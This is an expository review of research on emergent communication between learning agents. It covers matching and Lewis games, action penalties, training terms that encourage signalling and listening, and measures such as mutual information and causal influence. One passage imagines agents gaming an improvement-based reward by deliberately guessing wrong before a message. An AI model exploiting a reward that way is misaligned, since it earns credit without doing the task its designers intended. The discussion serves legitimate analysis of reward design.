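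Urn learning in the matching game shows why habits form faster than codes. Suppose the speaker has an urn for its action with one ball for each of A, B, C and D. After a first success with A, it adds an A ball, and its chance of choosing A rises from 25% to 40%. Every later success with A adds to the same urn, whichever message the speaker sent. The listener learns what *w* means only from the rounds in which the speaker sends *w*, about a quarter of them at the start, and may have to start again if the speaker begins to use *w* differently. If the listener comes to favour A, then A becomes the speaker's best choice, which makes the speaker favour A even more. As the speaker's habit grows, the value of a code, 1 − *q*, falls, and it may be small by the time the messages could have acquired a meaning.

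A bonus for varying actions only partly offsets this. An agent gets the bonus whether or not its messages signal those actions, and until the pair shares a code, a speaker that varies its actions causes more mismatches. The agent has to weigh the small, certain bonus against the larger reward for matching.

This experiment is weaker evidence about the matching game than it may seem. In many games with partly common interests, one pair of actions suits both players well enough that agents who settle on it may lose little by not talking. The experiment does show that a message channel and some exploration are not enough to make agents talk. Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random in every round, so that no single habit could work. The agents' messages began to match their actions, but listeners hardly used the messages. Dubova and colleagues keep the payoffs fixed and use an action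 penalty to discourage repetition.

### Evidence from 2026

Two studies from 2026 support parts of this explanation, though neither repeats the fixed-payoff experiment.

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied a case where pooling lowers both players' payoffs and the listener does not have to learn. They used Crawford and Sobel's game without the bias, so both players want the listener's number to be as close as possible to the true one. The speaker learns by Q-learning, while the listener knows the speaker's current code and always makes the best choice given the message. Calvano and colleagues proved that every stable outcome is highly informative, even if the speaker's messages carry no information at first. In their standard setting, the pair gains at least 98% of what perfect communication would add.

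The last few per cent are missing because of exploration, which a learner needs in order to find a code. The speaker sometimes sends a random message, so the listener cannot fully trust any message and chooses a number closer to the middle. The speaker then learns to exaggerate to compensate, and the most extreme numbers end up sharing a message. But the main result suggests that a single learner with something to report does find a code, so the trouble in the matching game probably comes from both agents learning at once and from the speaker having nothing it needs to report.

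Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, tested pairs of simulated robots on three tasks. In each task, one robot can see which of four values a variable has, and the other robot needs to know it. The robot that can see the value can send one of four messages at each step. The tasks differ in how much the robots can learn about each other without messages. In the first, an aircraft and a ground vehicle have no physical contact. In the second, two robot arms handle the same object, but only one arm can see the target. In the third, two humanoid robots carry an object by fixed handles, so each can feel the other move. Chauhan and Bera compared pairs that could not communicate, pairs that learned their own code, and pairs whose speaker used a code that the researchers had designed.

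| Task | No messages | Learned code | Designed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and ground vehicle | 0% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Two arms | 49.4% | 56.2% | 93.6% |
| Two humanoids | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

The humanoids resemble agents with a settled habit, since each already has enough information about what its partner is doing and a message adds nothing. The aircraft and ground vehicle are like players of a Lewis game. The ground vehicle fails without messages, and the pair almost always finds a code. The arms succeed about half the time without messages. Learning their own code barely helps, and the difference is within the range of chance, even though the designed code achieves near-perfect play with four messages. This fits the idea that learners who can manage without messages often fail to discover a code that would help them. The comparison is imperfect because the three tasks also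 differ in the robots' bodies and in what they have to do.

Chauhan and Bera then gave the arms a listener already trained with the designed code and let the pair keep learning. Success rose to 85.7%, compared with 56.2% when learning from scratch, so the robots could use and keep a code once they had one, but had difficulty finding one. Another learning method reached 69.1% on the same task without the pretrained listener, so the choice of method matters, though this method still fell well short of the designed code.

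## What does a penalty on repeated actions change?

Dubova and colleagues' action penalty makes it costly to keep choosing the same action, because choosing action A adds

min(0, 1/4 − p)

to the agent's reward, where p is A's share of its last 100 choices. The rule is simple enough to calculate how well it stops agents from settling on one action.

### What each way of playing earns

R is again the reward for a match, and its value is unknown. The payoffs below are calculated from Dubova and colleagues' rule, not taken from their simulations.

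If both players always choose A, then p is 1 and each has a penalty of 3/4. They match every time, so each earns R − 3/4 per round.

If both players ignore the messages and pick at random among the same k actions, they match in 1/k of the rounds. Each action makes up about 1/k of a player's recent choices, which costs the player 1/k − 1/4 per round. The average payoff is therefore

R/k − (1/k − 1/4) = 1/4 + (R − 1)/k

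If the players share a code and the speaker uses all four actions equally often, they always match and incur almost no penalty, so each earns about R. A speaker that picks its actions at random will sometimes use one of them 28 or 30 times in 100 by chance, and the resulting penalty averages about 0.017 per round. A speaker that cycles through the four actions avoids this penalty.

| Behaviour of the pair | Payoff per round | If R = 1/2 | If R = 1 | If R = 2 |
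|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose A | R − 3/4 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Random choice between two actions, no code | R/2 − 1/4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Random choice among four actions, no code | R/4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Code for two actions | R − 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Code for all four actions | about R | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

With the penalty, a perfect code earns about 0.75 more per round than always choosing A, whatever R is. If R is 1, the payoffs are the same as in a Lewis game with four equally likely states, about 1 with a perfect code and 0.25 with no messages. The penalty matters less as R rises, because the 0.75 is a smaller share of the payoff. If R is 2, players who always choose A earn 62.5% as much as players with a perfect code, and much more than players who vary their actions without a code.

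The penalty gives players a stronger reason to start a code than to finish it. Moving from one action to a two-action code reduces each player's penalty by 1/2 per round. Adding a third action reduces it by another 1/6, and adding the fourth by 1/12. While the listener is still learning what the fourth message means, the extra mismatches may lower payoffs by more than 1/12, so a pair could stop at three.

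### Can a pair still settle on one action?

Players earn more with a code than by always choosing A, but neither player can create a code alone. Always choosing A can therefore persist if a player who stops while the other continues ends up worse off.

Suppose both players have chosen A in each of their last 100 games. A player who chooses A again earns R − 3/4. A player who switches to B fails to match the other player and incurs no penalty, so they earn 0. A player who cares only about the next reward therefore stays with A whenever R is more than 3/4.

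Switching also reduces later penalties. Choosing B once instead of A lowers A's share by 1/100 for the next 100 games, which reduces the penalty by 1/100 each time the player chooses A in those games, or by about 1 in total. A player who takes this into account gives up R − 3/4 now to gain 1 later, so it stays with A only if R is at least 7/4. If R is 1, its best response to a partner who always chooses A is to choose A in 62.5% of games and spread the rest over B, C and D. This raises its average payoff from 0.25 to 0.39 and lowers its partner's from 0.25 to −0.125.

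Q-learners fall between these two cases. They multiply each later reward by a discount factor, a number no greater than 1, once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later savings are worth only 0.09, so the habit survives if R is more than 0.84. With 0.99, they are worth 0.63, and R would have to be more than 1.38. A pair with R = 1 could therefore stay stuck on A with a discount factor of 0.9 but not with 0.99.

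A similar calculation shows whether agents fall into the habit. Suppose R is 1 and one agent happens to choose A 31% of the time and each other action 23% of the time. Its partner ignores the messages and cares only about the next reward. Choosing A gives the partner a chance of matching that is 8 percentage points higher than for any other action, so it favours A until its penalty for A reaches 0.08, when A makes up 33% of its choices. The first agent then has reason to choose A even more often, and so on. If R is less than 3/4, each shift towards A is smaller than the one that caused it, and both agents return to using the four actions equally. An agent that fully counts its later penalties is less likely to fall into the habit, because each extra A also increases the penalty on its other choices of A. With R = 1, it would not favour A until its partner chose A more than about 44% of the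 time.

The penalty always makes a code more rewarding, but it stops agents from repeating a single action only if R is small enough or they look far enough ahead.

### Varying actions without messages

Agents can also avoid the penalty by varying their actions together without using the messages. If two agents play only with each other and have chosen the same action in each of their last 100 games, their networks receive identical histories as input. Both could then choose the action they have used least in those games, breaking ties by the same fixed order. If A makes up 26% of their recent choices, B and C 25% each and D 24%, both choose D. They would keep matching while varying their actions, even if the messages were pure noise.

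With this solution, the agents earn exactly R every round, because the least-used of four actions never has a share above 1/4 and so never incurs a penalty. A pair with a perfect code and a speaker that chooses its actions at random earns about 0.017 less. Raising the reward for matching would not favour the code, because both pairs match every time.

The network's design makes this solution fairly natural. A listener gets no random input, so once trained, a listener that ignores the message can vary its action only by following its history. The penalty already gives both agents a reason to avoid actions they have overused. They would still need to choose in the same way among the unpenalized actions, which two separate networks might not learn to do.

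The solution can also fail when one agent explores with a random action, because the agents' histories then differ and they may choose different actions in the following games. Agents with a code can recover in the next round, because the listener can follow the speaker's new message.

Random pairing in a group further weakens the strategy of playing one's least-used action. In a group of ten where anyone can meet anyone, only about 11 of an agent's last 100 games were with any one partner. The agents' histories come mostly from games with others, so their least-used actions will often differ. If the histories were unrelated, the strategy would produce a match only a quarter of the time. It is weakened less in a ring, where each agent meets only its two neighbours and plays about half its games with each. Some agents on ring networks did vary their actions as the penalty requires without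 using the messages. Dubova and colleagues report no test of whether agents match by history. One could test this by replacing the messages with random ones after training and checking whether agents still match more than a quarter of the time.

### A substitute for hidden states

A penalty on repeated actions gives the speaker in the matching game a reason to vary its action, which adds some of the variety that chance provides in a Lewis game. Once the speaker varies its action unpredictably, the listener faces the same problem as in a Lewis game.

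The substitution is imperfect because agents can choose to accept the penalty. No pair in a Lewis game can keep the state fixed, whereas two agents in the matching game can keep their action fixed for 3/4 per round. The penalty also falls on the listener. In a Lewis game, a listener that performs the same act twenty times in a row loses nothing if the state was the same each time. In the matching game, a listener that correctly follows its partners to B may be penalized for choosing B too often, even though the speakers chose B.

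Dubova and colleagues could have avoided these problems by having the program choose the speaker's action at random, but the speaker would have been reporting an instruction. The penalty keeps the game about the speaker's own intentions, but the agents can find other ways to avoid being penalized.

### Other ways to get agents to use messages

Randomising the game gives agents a reason to communicate, but they may still not learn how. Lowe and colleagues found this when they drew new payoffs every round, and it can also happen when the hidden states are random. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019), two agents each saw a different handwritten digit. The speaker sent one of 20 messages, and the listener had to give the sum of the two digits. A listener that ignores the messages can be right one time in ten. With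 ordinary reward alone, none of 50 runs did noticeably better than that.

Eccles and colleagues explain that both agents have to start using the channel before either benefits much. If the best play without messages is a fixed choice, a listener should ignore messages that are still close to random. The speaker then has little reason to improve them. Learners often need a bonus for varying their messages to explore, but the bonus makes this problem worse by keeping the messages close to random.

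They therefore added two terms to the agents' training. The speaker's term encourages it to use all its messages about equally often overall, but to choose less randomly in any particular situation. For example, it could send one message whenever it saw a 3 and another whenever it saw a 7. The listener's term encourages it to act differently from how it would act if the messages were blank. Neither term specifies what any message should mean.

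Eccles and colleagues also tried the terms in a treasure hunt. One agent could find the treasure easily but not reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search four tunnels. The table shows how many of 50 runs learned to communicate usefully, defined as a final reward above 0.2 out of 1 in the digit game and above 13 in the treasure hunt. The highest reward in 50 treasure hunt runs without communication was 13.

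| Added training terms | Digit game | Treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Speaker's term | 98% | 84% |
| Listener's term | 88% | 64% |
| Both terms | 100% | 94% |

The order of events in the digit game supports their explanation. With only the speaker's term, the listener's potential gain from using the channel rose first and the speaker's followed. With only the listener's term, the speaker's gain rose first. In each case, one agent's use of the channel gave the other something to learn from.

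Even so, the codes were often incomplete. In a typical successful treasure hunt, the agent that could find the treasure reported only on the rightmost tunnel, and the other had to search the rest itself, although a better code would have been useful.

Eccles and colleagues also gave the speaker an extra reward for influencing the listener's action, but this did not help, and again none of 50 runs of the digit game succeeded. Garrido-Merchán points out that when a listener ignores the messages, every message has zero influence, so the reward gives the speaker no reason to prefer one message to another. Eccles and colleagues note that the most influential messages also need not be related to the digit the speaker sees.

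In a Lewis-like game such as the digit game, agents already have a reason to want a code, and the two training terms help them find one. In the matching game, these terms would be a poor replacement for the penalty. A speaker that always chooses A could satisfy its term by linking its messages to its random input, and the listener would still have nothing to learn from the messages. The listener's term might push it away from always choosing A, but only by making it miss matches. Dubova and colleagues' supervised correction is closer in purpose to these terms than to the penalty, since it helps agents learn a code but doesn't give them a reason to have one.

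Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, tested a version of the speaker's term from Eccles and colleagues on a harder task. The speaker sees worked examples of a rule for transforming a coloured grid, such as rotating it and then swapping two colours. It sends eight symbols to a second network, which has to apply the rule to a new grid. When the speaker learned from reward alone and met rules of every length from the start, it sent nearly the same message whatever it saw, and the second network solved only 2.3% of new three-step rules. Adding the speaker's term raised this to 15.0%. A channel that could carry any numbers instead of eight symbols reached 19.2%.

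Capone got the same improvement without the extra term by changing the order of the training tasks. Training began with single-step rules, then moved to pairs and then triples, and the second network solved 15.8% of the new rules. The first stage had only a few dozen rules, all equally likely, and a speaker that sent a constant message did measurably worse than one that distinguished the rules. The speaker therefore never settled on a constant message.

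The action penalty encourages variety without rewarding information, since it depends only on which actions an agent chooses and how often. One of Capone's failed remedies shows that more variety does not necessarily make messages much more informative. Capone rewarded the speaker only for the second network's success on the grid cells that the rule changes. The speaker then used 13 to 16 different names for the thirty single-step rules instead of 6 or 7, but half the rules still shared one name, and the messages carried little more information about which rule was in force. The pair solved only 1.9% of new three-step rules. Across 50 runs, success closely tracked how well the message identified the rule.

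A reward can also depend on how much the messages improve the agents' choices. In Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, two agents each saw half of a picture and had to pick the right caption from ten. Each guessed once before exchanging messages and once afterwards. The agents did better when each received credit for the other's correct answer as well as its own. They did best when the reward was their combined improvement from the first guess to the second.

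This reward would remove the incentive for both players to always choose A in the matching game, provided the listener made an honest first guess. Both of its guesses would be A, so the improvement would be zero. But if the speaker always chose A, the listener could cheat by guessing B before the message and A after it, collecting the full reward every time without using the message. Cheating is harder in the caption game, because the right caption changes and an agent still has to find it for its second guess. But an agent could still increase its reward by deliberately getting its first guess wrong.

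### Is the result built in?

All these remedies invite the objection that the researcher built in the communication. Garrido-Merchán raises this objection to rewards for influence. Such a reward steers learners away from the equilibrium in which nobody listens, without removing it. Researchers should therefore report the reward as a way of choosing among equilibria, because "the game solved is not the game posed."

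The objection also applies to the action penalty, which changes the payoffs for everyone. Dubova and colleagues' simulations therefore cannot show that agents will start to communicate simply because they need to match. Lowe and colleagues' agents, which had fixed payoffs and no penalty, did not start to communicate.

But the penalty doesn't reward agents for sending or following messages. An agent that varies its actions but always sends *w* incurs no greater penalty than one whose messages match its actions. The penalty also doesn't favour any of the 24 perfect codes, or require an agent to use the same code when speaking and listening, or require ten agents to agree. Those are the outcomes that Dubova and colleagues set out to study. They compare networks under the same penalty, so the penalty alone cannot explain why one network produces a more widely shared code than another. It could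 still contribute to a difference, for example by making a partner's choice easier to predict from history in a ring than in a large, well-mixed group.

Every game in which a code forms has some feature that makes the code useful. In Lewis's game, that feature is a hidden state. In Calvano and colleagues' study, the speaker found an informative code without being rewarded for one, but the listener couldn't see the number the speaker reported and always made the best use of the message. These conditions are also design choices, and they serve much of the same purpose as the extra training terms used by Eccles and colleagues.

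People also lose distinctions when nothing encourages them to preserve these differences. Capone reanalysed an experiment by Kirby, Cornish and Smith in which each participant learned an artificial language from the previous participant's output. The language began with 27 different words for 27 meanings, but after ten generations only two to five words remained. When the experimenters removed words with more than one meaning from what each participant learned, about 16 survived. This supports the view that a code needs some pressure to keep its messages distinct, but it doesn't show that the pressure must come from the learners, since here too the experimenters supplied it.

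Unlike the other remedies, the action penalty has to stay in place for the code to be worth having, which supports the objection. In the digit game, agents earn nearly 1 with a good code and about 0.1 without one, so they would still benefit from keeping the code if Eccles and colleagues removed their extra training terms after it had formed. In the matching game without the penalty, a speaker that began to favour A would lose nothing, because the listener could follow its messages as before. The speaker's choices could drift until it always chose A, and the listener could then ignore the messages without either agent losing any reward.

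## How can one tell whether the messages are used?

The action penalty makes a code useful, but agents can still earn a high reward without one. A researcher therefore needs separate evidence that the speaker's messages carry information and that the listener acts on them.

### What the reward can show

In the matching game, two agents that ignore the messages and each choose their least-used action can earn as much as a pair with a shared code, so a high reward doesn't show that agents use the messages. Larger games have the same problem. In the game of *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019), one agent sees a fruit and another sees two tools. They exchange messages until one of them picks a tool, and both earn a reward if it is the better tool for that fruit. Agents can do well by learning which tools are useful in general, without discussing the fruit.

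Lowe and colleagues recommend training one set of agents with a message channel and another without. If the first set gets a higher reward, its agents are using the channel in some way. But equal rewards don't show that the messages are unused, because agents may use them to reach a result that agents without a channel reach by habit. A higher reward also doesn't always go with a more widely shared code. In Dubova and colleagues' first experiment, the network of agents with the highest reward had split into many local codes.

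Lowe and colleagues advise against a quicker test, which is to train agents with a channel, remove it, and see whether the reward falls. A neural network that has always received a message may behave erratically when that input goes blank, even if the messages never contained anything useful.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) shows that comparing accuracy with and without messages can mislead. In its set-up, one language-model agent passes its internal state to another as numbers instead of text, and the second agent answers a maths question. With the smaller of two models, adding the message lowered accuracy by only 1 percentage point. Messages that the sender had produced for a different question lowered accuracy by 6.17 points compared with no message, and the correct messages did 5.17 points better than these. So the content helped, but receiving any message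 at all hurt slightly more. On a harder set of questions, the correct messages raised accuracy by 15 points, but messages for a different question also raised it by 8.33.

Swapping one real message for another changes only the content, so it tests whether the messages are used better than cutting the channel does. This is easy in the matching game, where the listener has seen all four messages many times.

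### Informative speaking without listening

Lowe and colleagues divide communication into two parts. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message would make it behave differently than a blank one would. Almost any trained agent meets these definitions to a slight degree, so it is more useful to measure how strongly it meets them. When Lowe and colleagues reviewed the measures researchers were using, they found only one explicitly designed to detect listening.

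Lowe and colleagues used their games with random payoffs to test the seemingly natural assumption that a speaker learns to send informative messages only if somebody listens. In these games, both agents see each round's payoff tables before they exchange messages.

To measure signalling, Lowe and colleagues used the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, which is the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

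I = Σ p(a, m) × log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) × p(m)) ]

Here p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which the agent sends message m and then takes action a, and the sum runs over all pairs of messages and actions. If messages and actions are unrelated, p(a, m) equals p(a) × p(m), so the logarithm and the sum are both zero. With two equally common actions, the highest possible value is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693. In the games with two actions, the agents scored 0.202 and random messages scored about 0.001, so the agents' messages clearly signalled their next moves.

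Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents with scrambled messages. The program replaced each message with a random one before the other agent saw it. The message an agent sent therefore could not affect the other agent's behaviour or anyone's reward, so agents had nothing to gain from sending informative messages. The table gives the mutual information in each version of the experiment.

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
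|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling made no real difference to the score or the reward. The average reward was 1.43 in the normal two-action games and 1.42 in the scrambled ones.

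The last two rows show where the apparent signalling came from. In the normal design, an agent's network computes its message and its action from the same final hidden layer. As the network learns to choose good actions, that layer comes to differ between situations that call for different actions. The messages therefore tend to differ between those situations too, even if the message output's own weights are random and never change. When Lowe and colleagues gave each agent separate networks for messages and actions, the link between the two almost disappeared.

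The messages contained some information, but the listeners ignored it. To find out why, Lowe and colleagues trained another network to predict an agent's action with and without that agent's message. Removing the message hardly reduced the network's accuracy, because the payoff tables already revealed most of the same information.

Lowe and colleagues suspect that this failure can happen whenever messages and actions share layers, though they do not claim that it is common. Dubova and colleagues' agents have this design, so their speaking scores alone are weak evidence of communication.

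### Changing the message

To find out whether a listener uses a message, a researcher can change the message, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the listener's action changes. Lowe and colleagues call this measure the causal influence of communication. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues developed a version at about the same time in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and used it as a reward, as discussed in the previous section.

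The calculation for one round of the matching game goes as follows.

1. Record how likely the listener is to choose each action after the message it received. Suppose the message was *y* and the listener always responds to *y* with B.
2. Keep the listener's other inputs the same, replace *y* with each possible message in turn, and record the responses.
3. Average these responses, weighting each message by how often the speaker would send it. If the listener has a different action for each of the four messages and they are equally likely, the average is a 1/4 chance of each action.
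4. Measure how far the response to *y* is from this average. Here it is the natural logarithm of 1 divided by 1/4, which is ln 4, or 1.386. For a listener that ignores messages, the two are identical and the result is 0.

Lowe and colleagues' published values need careful interpretation because the lowest possible value is ln M, where M is the number of messages, rather than zero. The formula they print would give zero for a listener that ignores messages, and they don't explain the difference.

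| Game | Lowest possible value | Average in 1,000 test games | Games within 2% of the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 actions, 4 messages | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% |
| 4 actions, 6 messages | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% |
| 8 actions, 10 messages | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% |

An average of 1.408 in Lowe and colleagues' table indicates little influence, because it is only 0.022 above the floor of 1.386. In that table, 1.386 means that the listener ignores the messages, whereas on the scale used for the matching game in the four steps above, it means that the listener follows them perfectly.

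Causal influence can still mislead when a listener responds faithfully to a speaker whose messages are random. In the matching game, such a listener would get the maximum score but match only a quarter of the time. The simple version of the measure also covers only the listener's next action, so it misses effects that appear several steps later. For conversations, *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* measures how a message changes both the other agent's next action and its next message.

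Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, found signs of listening without deliberate speaking. They had language models send each other lists of ten numbers before playing a single round of a small game, then tested whether the listener's action depended on the most frequent number in the message. For comparison, they shuffled the messages between runs.

| Source of the numbers | Tests showing dependence |
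|---|---|
| Random number generator | 0 of 53 |
| Model told to communicate | 21 of 60 |
| Model told only to output random numbers | 23 of 57 |

Chance alone would produce about three positive results in each row. The listeners apparently reacted to numbers that no agent had sent as a message about as often as to deliberate messages. The zero in the first row is only weak reassurance, because truly random numbers of up to three digits rarely repeat, so the test may have had few patterns to find.

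### Measures for the matching game

Dubova and colleagues use measures that need only a record of the messages each agent sent and the actions it took. They liken each code to a dictionary that maps messages to actions, so an agent has two dictionaries.

Suppose two agents have these codes and use all four actions equally often.

| Message | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | A | A |
| *x* | B | B |
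| *y* | C | D |
| *z* | D | C |

**Consistency** measures how reliable a dictionary is. It is the mutual information between an agent's messages and its actions, divided by the average of their entropies. Entropy measures unpredictability. In base 2, it is 2 for four equally likely options, 1 for two, and 0 for a certainty. For agent 1, each message-action pair that occurs makes up a quarter of rounds, so the mutual information is log₂ [ (1/4) / (1/16) ] = 2. Both entropies are also 2, so consistency is 2/2 = 1, the maximum. Agent 2 also scores 1. Speaking consistency uses the messages an agent sends, and listening consistency uses those it receives.

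**Divergence between agents** measures how much two agents' dictionaries differ. For each message, one computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two agents' action distributions in the same role. This is the average distance of each distribution from their midpoint. In base 2 it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no actions in common. Agents 1 and 2 score 0 on *w* and *x*, and 1 on *y* and *z*, so their average divergence is 0.5.

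**Divergence within an agent** applies the same calculation to one agent's speaking and listening dictionaries. If agent 1 uses the same code in both roles, the result is 0.

**Signalling divergence** compares only how often agents send each message. Agents 1 and 2 send all four messages equally often, so their divergence is 0 even though their codes differ. If one sent only *w* and *x* and the other only *y* and *z*, it would be 1.

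**Predictability** is the divergence between an agent's actual choices and a perfectly even spread over all four options. One can calculate it for actions or for messages. It is 0 for an agent that uses all four actions equally and about 0.55 for an agent that always chooses A. (Peters and colleagues describe higher values as less predictable, which is the wrong way round.)

The next table shows these measures for four pairs of agents. In the third pair, each agent speaks using its own code from the table above but listens using the other agent's code.

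| | Same code | Different codes | Different codes, each understands the other's | Always A, random messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds matched | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Speaking consistency | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Listening consistency | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Divergence between agents | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Divergence within an agent | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Signalling divergence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
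| Predictability of actions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

No single row separates all four pairs. The second pair has perfect consistency but fails half the time. The first and third pairs earn the same reward, although the first has one code and the third has two. *Successful Misunderstandings* notes that most studies don't check whether agents that coordinate interpret messages in the same way.

When an agent uses only one action, as in the last pair, consistency is 0 because there is nothing for a message to predict. If the agent also sent only one message, both entropies would be 0 and the formula would be undefined. Both divergences in this pair are 0 because the two agents have identical dictionaries, but every entry in them is A. Low divergence is therefore good evidence of a shared code only when consistency is high.

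### What the measures miss

Consistency can give a good code and a bad one the same score, because having several messages for one action lowers the score as much as having one message for several actions. Suppose a speaker uses only A and B, sending *w* or *x* for A and *y* or *z* for B, with all four messages equally common. A listener can match the speaker's action every time. If another speaker uses all four actions equally often but sends *w* for A or B and *x* for C or D, a listener can match it only half the time. In both cases the mutual information is 1 bit and the entropies of the messages and actions average 1.5 bits, so consistency is 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

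Consistency can also be high when a code is nearly worthless. An agent that chooses A in 97% of rounds and B, C and D in 1% each, with a separate message for each action, has a consistency of 1. Because consistency is divided by entropy, it doesn't reflect how little there is to communicate. A listener that ignored this agent and always chose A would miss only 3% of rounds. Predictability detects this case, since the agent scores 0.46 out of a possible 0.55.

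The divergence between dictionaries is undefined for a message that one of the agents never uses, because there are no actions to compare. Computing it also requires counting how often each action follows each message, and Peters and colleagues point out that this becomes difficult in more complex languages.

The most serious gap is that none of these measures involves changing a message. Two agents could ignore messages and always match by choosing their least-used action. Because each agent's messages and actions share layers, each speaker's message might come to follow its action by accident. The listener takes the same action as the speaker, so its actions would line up with the messages too. If the accidental link were perfect and differed between the two agents, the pair would score exactly as in the third column of the table. In practice the link would probably be weaker. In Lowe and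 colleagues' two-action games it was about 30% of the maximum. Swapping the messages would show whether the listener's actions depend on them.

Dubova and colleagues took their consistency measure from Lowe and colleagues but did not use causal influence.

Listening consistency can also miss listeners that do use the messages. In an example from Lowe and colleagues, the payoffs are random, the speaker always announces its action truthfully, and the listener picks the best reply for that round's payoffs. Averaged over many rounds, the listener chooses each action equally often after every message, so the mutual information is 0 even though the listener uses the message every time. The matching game mostly avoids this problem because the best reply to a given message is nearly always the same action.

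### Reading what the messages mean

Codes with longer messages don't fit into a four-by-four table. Reading them takes other tools, and several have appeared recently.

*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) presents a program that looks for the smallest meaningful pieces of agents' messages. Given a collection of messages and a description of what each was about, the program finds the string of symbols and the piece of meaning with the highest mutual information, records them as a pair, deletes them wherever they occur together, and repeats this on what remains. In one game about coloured shapes, it found that the string 7, 7 meant "not blue" and that 32 meant "circle". The true meanings in agents' codes are unknown, so Boldt and Mortensen tested the program on artificial languages they had built. It recovered the pairs much better than older methods from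 machine translation, but did worse when there were few messages or when one string carried several meanings.

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) describes a program that groups messages by a property of the picture the speaker saw, such as the shape of an object, and finds the positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. It then discards positions that never change in any group. In one experiment with pairs of shapes, seven of the ten positions in each message never changed. The other three carried information about the shapes, such as whether both were filled in, but not about how they were arranged. This fits the fact that listeners found the right picture only about 24% of the time.

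When the same kind of agents described photographs, the listeners were correct about 95% of the time, but the code was harder to read. For one speaker, the program could only link long combinations of symbols to single properties, such as one combination for "skateboarding". Agents can therefore communicate well using a code that such a tool can't break into parts.

Both tools use only the speaker's messages, so they measure signalling but not listening. Lowe and colleagues' speakers sent messages that correlated with their own actions even when scrambling kept the messages from reaching anyone. Such a tool could have produced a partial dictionary of those messages. To show that a dictionary entry is used in communication, a researcher also has to change the message and observe the listener's response. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) does this by replacing a learned symbol with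 a shuffled one while keeping the listener's situation the same. It treats the result as a local effect within one designed game, which doesn't establish that the symbol has a meaning people could understand.

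## What changes when a pair becomes a group?

Two agents can succeed in every game while each speaks in one code and listens in another. In simulations this happens about half the time. Adding a third agent rules out this mismatch if all three play one another. Adding many more agents has much less effect than researchers expected.

### Success without a shared code

Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues show this in *Successful Misunderstandings* with the smallest Lewis game. The state is red or green, the listener opens or closes a switch, and the program randomly decides at the start of each run which action suits which state. Because the two agents are in separate environments, the speaker never sees what the listener does. Both agents receive +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. No agent sees a state together with the action that suited it.

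Suppose that opening suits red and closing suits green. Two agents that take turns as speaker could develop these habits.

| | When it sees red | When it sees green | When it hears *x* | When it hears *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | says *x* | says *y* | closes | opens |
| **Agent 2** | says *y* | says *x* | opens | closes |

The two agents never fail. When agent 1 sees red, it says *x* and agent 2 opens the switch; when agent 2 sees red, it says *y* and agent 1 opens the switch. But agent 1 would close the switch if it heard *x* itself. If it assumed that agent 2 interprets messages the same way, it would wrongly conclude that red calls for closing the switch.

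Kondylidis and colleagues count the speaker's intent as met when the listener does what the speaker would have done on hearing its own message. If the game succeeds but the intent is not met, the result is a successful misunderstanding.

The agents learn much like urn learners, but they keep running totals of reward instead of balls. A speaker invents a new message when no existing one fits the state best, and agents forget messages they have not used in their last 20 games. Random exploration falls from 20% to zero over the first 5,000 rounds.

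After 10,000 rounds, pairs earned the full reward of 1.00 and used 2.03 messages on average, close to the minimum of two. The speaker's intent was met in only 49% of rounds, an average over runs in which the agents shared one code and runs in which they used opposite codes. Kondylidis and colleagues put each kind at 40% of their 1,000 runs. The standard deviation of 0.49 across runs suggests that each was closer to half, since it is almost the largest possible and leaves few runs in between.

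One would also expect half by chance, because nothing in the game links the two agents' speaking codes, and two independent choices between two codes agree half the time.

### Adding a third agent

Halfway through each run, the program changed who could play whom, then continued for another 10,000 rounds. The table shows the results at the end of each half.

| Agents in the first half | Reward | Intent met | Change | Reward afterwards | Intent met afterwards |
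|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 | 70% |
| Three, all meeting | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 | 99% |
| Three, two of whom never meet | 0.99 | 50% | Everyone can meet | 0.71 | 69% |

Because a failure costs 1, a reward of 0.80 means that about 90% of rounds succeeded, and 0.71 means about 86%.

The newcomer fails when it joins two agents with opposite codes. One says *x* for red and the other says *x* for green, so whatever the newcomer does on hearing *x* is wrong for one of them. Its own messages have the same problem. If the agents had only two messages, a third of the rounds in these runs would fail. The other half of runs have a shared code, so the average reward across all runs would be about 0.67.

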